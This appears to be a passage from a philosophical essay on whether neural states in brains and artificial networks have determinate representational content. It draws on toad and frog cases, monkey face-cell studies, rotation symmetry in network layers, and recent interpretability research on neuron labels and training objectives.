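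The appeal to history is harder to accept, because it implies that two brains could be exactly alike although only one of them represents anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses Davidson's story of the Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Shea accepts that the duplicate's states have no settled content at first and acquire it only as the duplicate learns from its successes and failures. Ordinary toads do have a history, so the story gives no reason to doubt that their states have content. But if Shea is right, even a perfect recording of a toad's brain would leave out some of the facts that fix what its states represent.

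### Egan's objection to Shea

Egan, in her review of Shea's book, argued that his theory contains a pragmatic element he hadn't noticed. A state stands in many objective relations to the world, and Shea has to choose among them. Being at L explains the rat's success directly, whereas the dot explains it only if we add that the dot is at L. Egan thinks the distinction between direct and indirect explanations depends on the observer.

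Shea answers that causes determine content and explanations only describe those causes. Similarly, longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but their length depends on their word count, not on that difficulty. He adds that even if causal relations in biology depended on observers, content would be no more interest-relative than the properties other sciences study.

Shea seems right about the rat. Anyone could move the dot and check whether the same route from L still led to food, and the result wouldn't depend on what they hoped to explain. The frog is harder, and Shea admits that it may be unclear whether the cause of its survival was a fly or a flying nutritious object. A similar test favours the nutritious object, because a fly without nutrients would not have helped the frog's ancestors and an edible beetle would have. But we could also describe the cause as protein, or as certain amino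 acids, and the causal story doesn't settle how specific the description should be.

Egan's other objection is that correlations between inner states and the environment already explain the animal's success, so content adds nothing. Shea replies that correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but that we need the history of stabilisation to explain why the outcome counts as a success. Egan could add this history to her theory proper as one more fact, and then she and Shea might agree on all the facts but not on whether to call them content. Shea calls them content because they occur together throughout nature. Learning and selection favour outcomes that an animal can produce robustly, and a good way to produce them is to compute with states that correlate with the world. He concludes that representations are "discovered", even in simple systems whose behaviour we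 could explain without them.

### What the brain can read

Other realists look for the missing facts in the present brain. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) distinguish between the information an experimenter can decode from a recording and the information other parts of the brain can decode from the same activity. They think neuroscientists have mostly measured the first and described it as the second.

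Their simplest example is a thermostat with a wire running from a temperature gauge to a heater. In one design, the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current turns the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. Someone who measured only the wire could not tell which design it belonged to.

The same problem arises in brain scanning. A computer can use activity across the whole primary visual cortex to work out which way the stripes in a picture run. But a cell in the next visual area receives input from only a small part of that cortex, so perhaps no cell there combines the signals as the computer does. An experimenter can also use the positions of active cells to locate an object, because neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. It is unclear how another brain area could use those positions, since the spikes it receives don't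 indicate where the cell that sent them is. Researchers have reconstructed such a map of the visual field in a patient called DF, who was nevertheless very bad at judging objects' relative positions.

Better experiments can test what the brain uses. In a study that de-Wit and colleagues praise, van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded from an early visual area, V1, and a later one, V4. Inducing fast rhythms in V1 increased activity in V4, while inducing slow rhythms in V4 increased activity in V1. These results indicate which rhythm affects which receiving area, even though an experimenter might decode something from either rhythm in either area.

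De-Wit and colleagues conclude that there is no objective information, because information always depends on a receiver. But the receiver is usually another part of the brain, which would be there even if nobody were recording, so their conclusion does not by itself support the second premise. The information is relative to that part of the brain rather than to an observer, just as the moon's motion is relative to the earth. Even if two brain areas used different aspects of one cell's activity, there would still be a fact about what each used.

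However, a receiver determines only which differences in the signal matter, not what those differences represent. The heater comes on when current flows, whether we say that the current means "the room is cold" or "the metal strip in the gauge has bent". To identify the content, we also need to know how the signal relates to the world.

### Two kinds of face cell

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's demand that content belongs to the theory proper only if it is essential to a state and fixed by a natural relation. He tries to meet both conditions with an example from the monkey brain, and he thinks some neuroscientists already meet them.

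His example is an experiment by Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They took 200 photographs of faces and marked 58 landmarks on each by hand, such as points along the outline of the face. The landmarks' positions gave each face's shape. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, so that the faces differed only in appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. Principal components analysis reduced shape to 25 numbers and appearance to another 25. Changing the first shape number alters the hairline, face width and eye height together.

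Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 realistic faces, each from 50 randomly chosen numbers. They showed the faces to two macaques and recorded 205 cells in patches of the brain that respond strongly to faces. On average, a cell's firing varied reliably with about six of the 50 numbers. Most cells in the middle patches varied more with shape, and most in a patch further forward varied more with appearance.

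The cells in both places seemed to do the same calculation. With three numbers instead of 50, two for shape (s₁ and s₂) and one for appearance (a), a pair of invented cells might fire like this:

shape cell = 20 + 3s₁ + 4s₂

appearance cell = 20 + 5a

Each cell multiplies the numbers that describe a face by its own weights and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product. Faces with the numbers (2, 1, −1) and (−2, 4, 3) both make the shape cell fire at 30, although all three of their numbers differ. Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by designing faces for particular cells while recording from them. The cells responded almost identically to very different faces, as long as the weighted sum stayed the same.

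Chang and Tsao could also use weighted sums of the cells' responses to reconstruct the face a monkey had seen. The reconstruction was good enough to pick out the right face from 40 about 75 per cent of the time. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary also titled *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim that the study "cracked the code" by which primates recognise individuals. The reconstruction was certainly the experimenters' work. They had recorded the cells one after another, and they note that a brain using their method would need the cells to fire at the same time.

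### Same function, different content

Egan says that scientists classify neural states by the mathematical functions they compute. Heemskerk replies that the two kinds of face cell compute the same function, a dot product, and that Chang and Tsao classify them by whether they carry information about shape or appearance. Chang and Tsao don't classify the cells by location, since each area contains some of both kinds.

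One could object that the two cells compute different functions because their weights differ. Heemskerk answers that nothing in mathematics explains why a cell has its weights. They reflect how it responds to faces, and we would learn nothing about recognition from a list of weights that we couldn't connect to faces. Egan could accept this and put the connection in the ecological component of her theory, which already includes regular links between inner states and the world. Heemskerk finds that component too permissive, since faces are also regularly linked with hands, which play no part in recognising a face. He wants to include only what the cells can pick up and later areas can decode.

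Heemskerk also has to show that a change in content would change the system itself. He imagines that all faces become flat, like mannequins' faces, and that each gives off its own sound, which the shape cells now carry instead. The monkey then either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them in a different way. But the cells now receive different inputs, so the mechanism has changed along with the content. In Egan's story of Visua, the same mechanism tracks edges on Earth and shadows on another planet. A closer parallel to her story would be a planet where masks reflect the same light as faces do here. The cells would work as before and would no longer track faces, but they would still track shape, because masks have shapes too. A realist can therefore answer Egan more easily about "shape" than about "face", and Heemskerk treats "face" as a gloss in this case.

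To show how a receiver can rule out a possible content, Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. Philosophers call something "grue" if it is green and seen before a certain date, here 2040, or blue and seen after it. An experimenter with a clock could use the neuron to detect grue things, by looking for 50 spikes a second before 2040 and 100 afterwards. But if the next neurons in the circuit treat any rate above 50 spikes a second as 50, the rest of the brain could not use the signal this way. Neander rules out grue by looking at the detector instead of the receiver. A real grue detector would need a clock as well as detectors for green and blue, and an ordinary colour cell has no clock.

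These arguments do exclude grue, but Heemskerk doesn't mention that the example also excludes "green". If the later neurons respond to 100 spikes as they do to 50, their responses don't distinguish green from blue, so the signal could mean at most "green or blue" to them.

Decoding also settles less about the toad's case than Heemskerk suggests. He says that flies may make the toad's feeding more successful although the toad can decode only little black dots. But if nine in ten small dark things in a pond are prey, a brain that can detect small dark things can also predict prey correctly nine times in ten. To exclude "prey", Heemskerk must require the visual system to be causally sensitive to whatever the brain decodes, which is Neander's principle. Someone who prefers Shea's theory has no reason to accept that principle.

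### Axes or the space they span

Heemskerk identifies the cells' content with the technical notion of shape that Chang and Tsao defined, down to the particular components. Those components came from hand-marked landmarks and one database of 200 faces. Whether decoding could favour them over another set is a question that the invented shape cell can help to answer. A colleague might replace s₁ and s₂ with

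u = (3s₁ + 4s₂)/5 and v = (4s₁ − 3s₂)/5

The cell then fires at 20 + 5u, so it now varies with one shape number instead of two. The finding that a cell follows about six dimensions on average therefore depends on the choice of axes, as the labels "pure" and "mixed" do.

Decoding can't settle whether the cells encode s₁ and s₂ or u and v. A brain area that can recover s₁ and s₂ by taking weighted sums of the cells' responses can recover u and v in the same way, since u and v are weighted sums of s₁ and s₂. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later study of face cells, describes the population as encoding a face space, and a space has no preferred axes unless something else determines them.

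Changing the axes doesn't change which faces a cell responds to equally, and this fixes a direction in the space, whatever we call it. The contrast between shape and appearance also remains, because the shape cell fires at the same rate for two faces that differ only in skin colour, and the appearance cell doesn't. Heemskerk's main contrast therefore depends less on the choice of axes than his detailed contents do.

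The choice of space matters too. Chang and Tsao compared their 50 numbers with 50 "Eigenface" components, produced by applying principal components analysis directly to images without aligning the landmarks. Their own numbers explained on average 57 per cent of the variation in a cell's responses, and the Eigenface components about 30 per cent. They call their axes "not arbitrary but meaningful" because every point in the space is a realistic face, but that would still be true if the axes were rotated, so it gives no reason to prefer the original ones. The comparison also somewhat favoured their own numbers, because they had used them to generate the test faces. Still, the cells fitted their space better than the rival one, which counts against the claim that nothing in the system favours one choice of variables.

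In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested whether face cells favour particular axes. They trained a network to compress pictures of faces into a few numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them, with a penalty that encouraged the numbers to vary independently. They then measured how well a single number could account for the responses of each of 159 face cells. The network's numbers matched single cells better than the hand-made shape and appearance axes did. When they replaced the recorded responses with weighted mixtures of them, the match became much worse. If only the space mattered, mixing the responses should have made little difference, so the cells do seem to favour some axes over others.

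These axes still don't have built-in verbal labels. When 300 people chose from 17 options to name what each of the network's 11 numbers changed in a face, an average of about 32 per cent chose the most popular name, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance. We also don't know whether later brain areas read the cells one by one. If they take weighted sums, they can use the mixtures just as well.

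The direction a cell follows may also change over time. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, compared how face cells respond to faces and to other objects. For about the first 100 milliseconds, the cells followed the same direction for both, one that distinguishes faces from other things. Then, if the picture showed a face, many of the cells (62 per cent in one area) reversed direction and began to follow finer differences between faces. Chang and Tsao had decoded faces from activity averaged between 50 and 300 milliseconds, which would mix the two stages. Perhaps the early activity represents how face-like something is, and the later activity what sort of face it is. In that case, "face" could be more than a gloss on what the early activity represents.

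### How much indeterminacy is harmless?

None of these accounts narrows the candidates to one in every case, and some realists don't think it needs to. Heemskerk agrees with Ramsey that we should expect and tolerate some indeterminacy. He argues that content needs to be only as determinate as anything else scientists can test. Several mathematical functions can model the same neural tissue, but Egan doesn't conclude from this that the function is a gloss. Any remaining indeterminacy is harmless if the rival descriptions pick out the same phenomena.

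This is a good defence in some cases. A face can be described by s₁ and s₂ or by u and v, and the two descriptions agree for every face, so either will do. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" are not equivalent in this way, because only the second covers an edible flying beetle. That difference would hardly affect any explanation of the frog's behaviour in a pond without beetles, but if one meal in ten is a beetle, the label "fly" makes a tenth of the frog's successful meals count as mistakes.

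The defence doesn't cover the dispute between Neander and Shea, whose theories disagree about whether the toad makes an error each time it snaps at a strip of card. If Shea is right, it does, and the only open question may be what to say about the beetle. Egan could still say that the theorist's purposes settle that question, but they would settle much less than in her own account, where they also determine whether a frog is wrong about a pellet.

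## What artificial networks add

The dispute about the toad depends partly on facts that are hard to get, such as which signals later cells can use and which past successes shaped the circuit. In an artificial network, researchers can read every activation, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. They also know what the training rewarded. If labels for neurons depended on the observer only because brains are hard to record from, labels for features in artificial networks should not depend on the observer.

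### Which axes a network favours

The activity of one layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, so we can plot it as a point on a graph with one axis per neuron. Recordings from face cells gave some evidence that those cells favour certain axes over others. In an artificial network, we can tell from the design whether any axes are special.

Call the layer's activity h and the weights that the next layer applies to it W. The next layer then receives Wh. Suppose an engineer rotates the activity, so that h becomes Rh, and replaces W with WR⁻¹, where R⁻¹ is the reverse rotation. The next layer receives

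(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

which is what it received before. If the layer only adds and multiplies, the engineer can produce the rotated activity by multiplying the weights that feed the layer by R. The two networks then give the same output for every input.

The symmetry breaks if the layer also applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A common one, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. In this example, two neurons feed one unit, and the rotation turns (p, q) into (0.6p + 0.8q, −0.8p + 0.6q):

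| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the two neurons | 2, −1 | 0.4, −2.2 |
| Weights on them | 3, 4 | 5, 0 |
| Unit receives, without ReLU | 2 | 2 |
| Activity after ReLU | 2, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| Unit receives, with ReLU | 6 | 2 |

Without ReLU, the unit receives 2 in both networks, although it draws on both neurons in the original network and only one in the rotated network. A purely linear stage therefore has no special axes, and exchanging one set for another only changes the coordinates. With ReLU, the unit receives 6 in the original network and 2 in the rotated one. When the function f acts on each neuron separately, WR⁻¹f(Rh) generally differs from Wf(h). The design therefore fixes the axes but not their order or scale, since the engineer can still swap two neurons, or double one neuron's activity and halve the weights on it, without affecting the output.

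For such a layer, the second premise of the argument for indeterminacy is false if it concerns the choice of axes. A researcher can describe the activity along any axes, but the network sets negative values to zero along only one set of them. This fact concerns the vehicles of representation rather than their content. Suppose a neuron adds the values of two options and passes on the total only if it is positive. That is a reason to treat the total, rather than the value of the left option, as the neuron's variable. But the arithmetic doesn't determine whether the neuron represents the total value of two drinks, the total brightness of two lights or nothing at all.

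*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can lie at right angles to each other without lining up with the favoured neuron axes. If two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic, even though the network has as many neurons as features.

Training can also favour axes that the finished computation doesn't need. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. In theory no entry in this list should matter more than any other, but Caples and Neuhaus report that the entries vary widely in scale. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier ruled out several causes, and the main remaining candidate was Adam, a training method that adjusts its steps separately for each number being trained. If Adam is the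 cause, these axes are special because of the network's history, which realists such as Shea also appeal to, but to explain content.

### One neuron in three datasets

Even with full access to a network, the label researchers give a neuron can depend on which data they choose to look at. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, by looking at the sentences in a dataset that activated each neuron most. Neuron 221 seemed to encode a single concept in one dataset, a different concept in a second, and yet another in a third, which contained text from books. They found the same illusion throughout the model. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different datasets as entirely unrelated.

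Suppose a neuron's activity is 9 for song titles, 7 for battles and 5 for recipes. Even though its weights stay the same, a researcher who looks only at the strongest responses will label it "songs" after testing it on a collection of music reviews, "battles" after a history book with no songs in it, and "recipes" after a cookbook.

This is good evidence for the first premise, that labels vary with the observer's choices. It is weak evidence about content, because anyone who pooled the three datasets would find all three responses. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish a direction that matches a concept within one dataset from one that matches it globally. The label "songs" accurately describes what the neuron responds to among music reviews, but not what it responds to in general.

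Results like this helped turn researchers away from neurons. In 2023, Anthropic concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers began to use sparse autoencoders instead, which are second networks trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The observer's choices still matter, because, as Williams and colleagues explain, the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose among the results. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They suggest that researchers could choose the level that suits their purpose, as biologists do when they study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these the animal is really made of. That would be plurality among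 vehicles, though the rotation argument limits it, since the network applies its nonlinear function along only some sets of axes.

### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. One of them, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, is in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer, which Cammarata blames on the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

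For language models, Cammarata counts "poles", meaning the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how weak an activation one examines and on what one counts as a single job. Similar idioms in two languages, for example, could count as one job or two. Counting poles rather than neurons is also a choice, because a neuron with a different job on each side can be counted as two poles with one job each or as one neuron with two jobs.

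So "polysemantic" is still an observer's label, just as "mixed" is for neurons in the brain. Cammarata thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more, which is a question about the network. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its responses unrelated, even though its training history connects them.

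Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether labels for neurons predict anything. They used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word through a few of its many specialised parts. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity predicted from the description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let them write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

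They also found that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold, so whether bigger models are tidier depends on whether one counts the share or the number of neurons kept.

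In Dennett's terms, a description that predicts a neuron's activity this well captures a real pattern, but an exception to the pattern need not be an error. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Its response to a tornado might be a mistake if its content is "Colorado", but not if its content is "Colorado and sometimes tornadoes". These experiments make it much harder to say that labels for neurons are arbitrary, but they were not designed to distinguish an error from a second role.

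### What a neuron adds

Most labels come from the inputs that activate a neuron. A neuron in a transformer also adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, label neurons by what they add. They translate each addition into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

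One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who looked only at these unrelated inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although it does only one thing on the output side. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

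This figure doesn't contradict Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at what activates a neuron, because a neuron can respond to many things and still contribute only one. The two kinds of label resemble the rival contents of the toad's state, since Neander starts from what a state responds to and Shea from what it helps to bring about. In the network, though, the labels may not really disagree. "Fires at passwords and Gospels" and "adds *John*" are both true, because the first describes what activates the neuron and the second describes what the neuron then does.

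The output label more plausibly bears on content, because it describes what the rest of the network receives. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer what a model writes. As detectors, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered about as well as trained methods. So these neurons carry information about something and affect behaviour in a related way. But "adds *John*" sounds more like an instruction than a report, and an instruction can be unhelpful without being inaccurate. We can say that the neuron is wrong to add "John" after a question about the second Gospel only if we have a standard for what it should have added.

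### Reading digits from the wiring

If a network's internal structure could fix content by itself, no such standard would be needed. Lässig (2025) tested something close to this idea in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*. A file of bits can be a picture or a song depending on the program that opens it. Lässig holds that a conscious brain state can't be ambiguous in this way, and suggests that relations among neurons remove the ambiguity.

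Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each output neuron had 50 incoming weights. Lässig then shuffled the output neurons and tried to identify each one's digit from the weights alone. The first step was to calculate how similar each pair of neurons' weights were, which gave a ten-by-ten table. A computer then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the neurons and picked the one whose table best matched a reference.

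The method identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, it was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions and so can't be used to tell them apart.

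The reference matters most for interpreting the result, because Lässig made it by averaging the tables of five networks in which each neuron's digit was already known. The wiring shows which neuron occupies the same place in the pattern as the known 3, and the known networks supply the label "3". A second decoder, trained on 800 networks with known digits, got 75 per cent right with dropout and 25 per cent without. Lässig's formula for ambiguity measures what remains uncertain given the representation and its context, so the perfect score means that no ambiguity remains once someone has provided the context.

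Suppose one of these networks were trained on mirror-image digits. It has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so mirroring the images amounts to renumbering its pixels. On average, the weights into the output neurons would come out the same. Lässig's method would then give the label "3" to a neuron that had only ever learned to recognise mirror-image 3s. The same would happen if the pixels were scrambled, as long as every image was scrambled in the same way. To tell these contents apart, we would have to know what the network's inputs are connected to, as well as its internal wiring.

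The difference between ordinary and dropout training raises another problem for the view that the pattern of similarities fixes content. On that view, the output neurons of the ordinary networks would represent digits less definitely than those of the dropout networks, although both sort the same images equally well. More plausibly, both represent digits, and dropout makes the pattern easier for an observer to match. The experiment shows that a neuron's place in a network can be far from arbitrary, but it doesn't show that this place is the neuron's content.

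Landau and Keren make the same objection to the more ambitious claim that large models increasingly agree in how they organise their inputs because they are all approaching the structure of reality. They argue that two models can treat the same pairs of inputs as similar even if nothing determines what a given state represents or when it is mistaken. They also report work from 2026 in which much of the agreement disappeared once researchers accounted for bigger models producing more chance correlations.

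### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property only if it meets three criteria, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) both discuss:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform a task.
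3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

One of Harding's examples is grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to write "are" rather than "is", so it needs to track whether the subject is plural. Researchers can test whether the model's activations carry this information by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict number from them. A successful probe shows only that someone can decode the number. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers change the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the model now writes "is".

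An intervention has to change the information the researcher means to change. In English, most plural nouns end in "s", so an intervention that removes information about grammatical number may also remove information about spelling. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that one popular method of erasing information can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. Better experiments can decide between the two by using words like "children", which is plural but doesn't end in "s", and "bus", which is singular but does. Williams and colleagues offer this problem as a reason for researchers to use philosophical theories of content when deciding which rival contents to test and what evidence would count. Under some theories, researchers would test for information, and under others, for a match between the structure of the activity and the structure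 of what it represents.

The third criterion, misrepresentation, bears on content most directly and has attracted the most resistance. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats it as redundant for beliefs. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything, and also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a particular task. But without the possibility of error, "plural" is no better a description of the pattern's content than "plural, or whatever else produces this activity". Suppose a researcher sets the pattern to its singular value while the subject is "keys", and the model writes "is". We can say that the pattern misrepresents the subject only if something besides the pattern's own causes makes "plural" the right value.

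A decoder can supply such a standard, but the standard then depends on which decoder is chosen. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose that activity represents whatever a chosen readout recovers from it, and misrepresents when the readout differs from the true signal. If someone looks at a rope and reports a snake, the activity misrepresents the rope as a snake relative to the person's report. Two readouts of the same activity can therefore give it two contents. Choosing the person's own report as the readout at least reflects something the system does. If the readout is a program that an experimenter trained, the content is observer-relative, though still determinate for each program.

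### Can a training objective set the standard?

Harding's use criterion refers to a task, and in a network we know what task the training rewarded. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss, or error, is −log₂ p bits, so the loss is 1 bit when p is one half and 2 bits when p is one quarter. The training procedure works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a network that predicts well in many different circumstances.

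That looks very much like a task function in Shea's sense, and Landau and Keren think his theory suits artificial networks for this reason. People chose the task, as they did for the trained monkeys, but its effects don't depend on how anyone now describes it. A network's history is also far easier to study than a toad's. Researchers can save copies of a network during training, or repeat the training with different text, and find out which conditions made a neuron's contribution useful.

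The training objective determines content most clearly for output neurons. In Lässig's networks, training raised one output neuron's activity for images labelled 3, so its activity for an image labelled 8 is an error whatever an observer calls the neuron. Even so, an output neuron's content could be either the digit or the label people gave the image. If the people who labelled the images called a badly written 7 a "1", training would reward the network for agreeing with them, so the content "labelled 1" would fit the objective better than "1".

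Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose many web pages say a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds. A model that assigns a high probability to "three" after "a goldfish's memory lasts" will have a lower loss on those pages, although the claim is false. The state behind this prediction is accurate if it represents what the text will say, but wrong if it represents how long goldfish remember things. The training objective rewards the prediction, which favours the view that the state represents the text. A defender of the other view could reply that predicting text usually works because writers describe the world, much as snapping at small dark things usually works because they are prey.

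Grammatical number is an easier case because it is a property of the text itself, so the two kinds of content don't differ. The pattern might still mean "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb comes next". These can differ in British English, as in "the team are playing". A researcher could use such sentences to check which meaning the pattern matches and which one the rest of the network relies on.

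Hidden neurons have no targets of their own. Training adjusts them only through their effect on the final loss, so the objective determines whether a neuron helped but not what it was supposed to represent. To determine that, we need to know what the neuron responds to, what later layers do with its output and why that combination reduced the loss. Neander and Shea disagree about how to combine these facts. Further training can complicate the history, since Shone and Dunlap found that models trained for a new purpose reuse the functions their neurons acquired earlier. A neuron that once lowered the loss by adding "John" may later help a model to please its users. If the two objectives require it to fire in different circumstances, a theory based on history must specify which objective counts.
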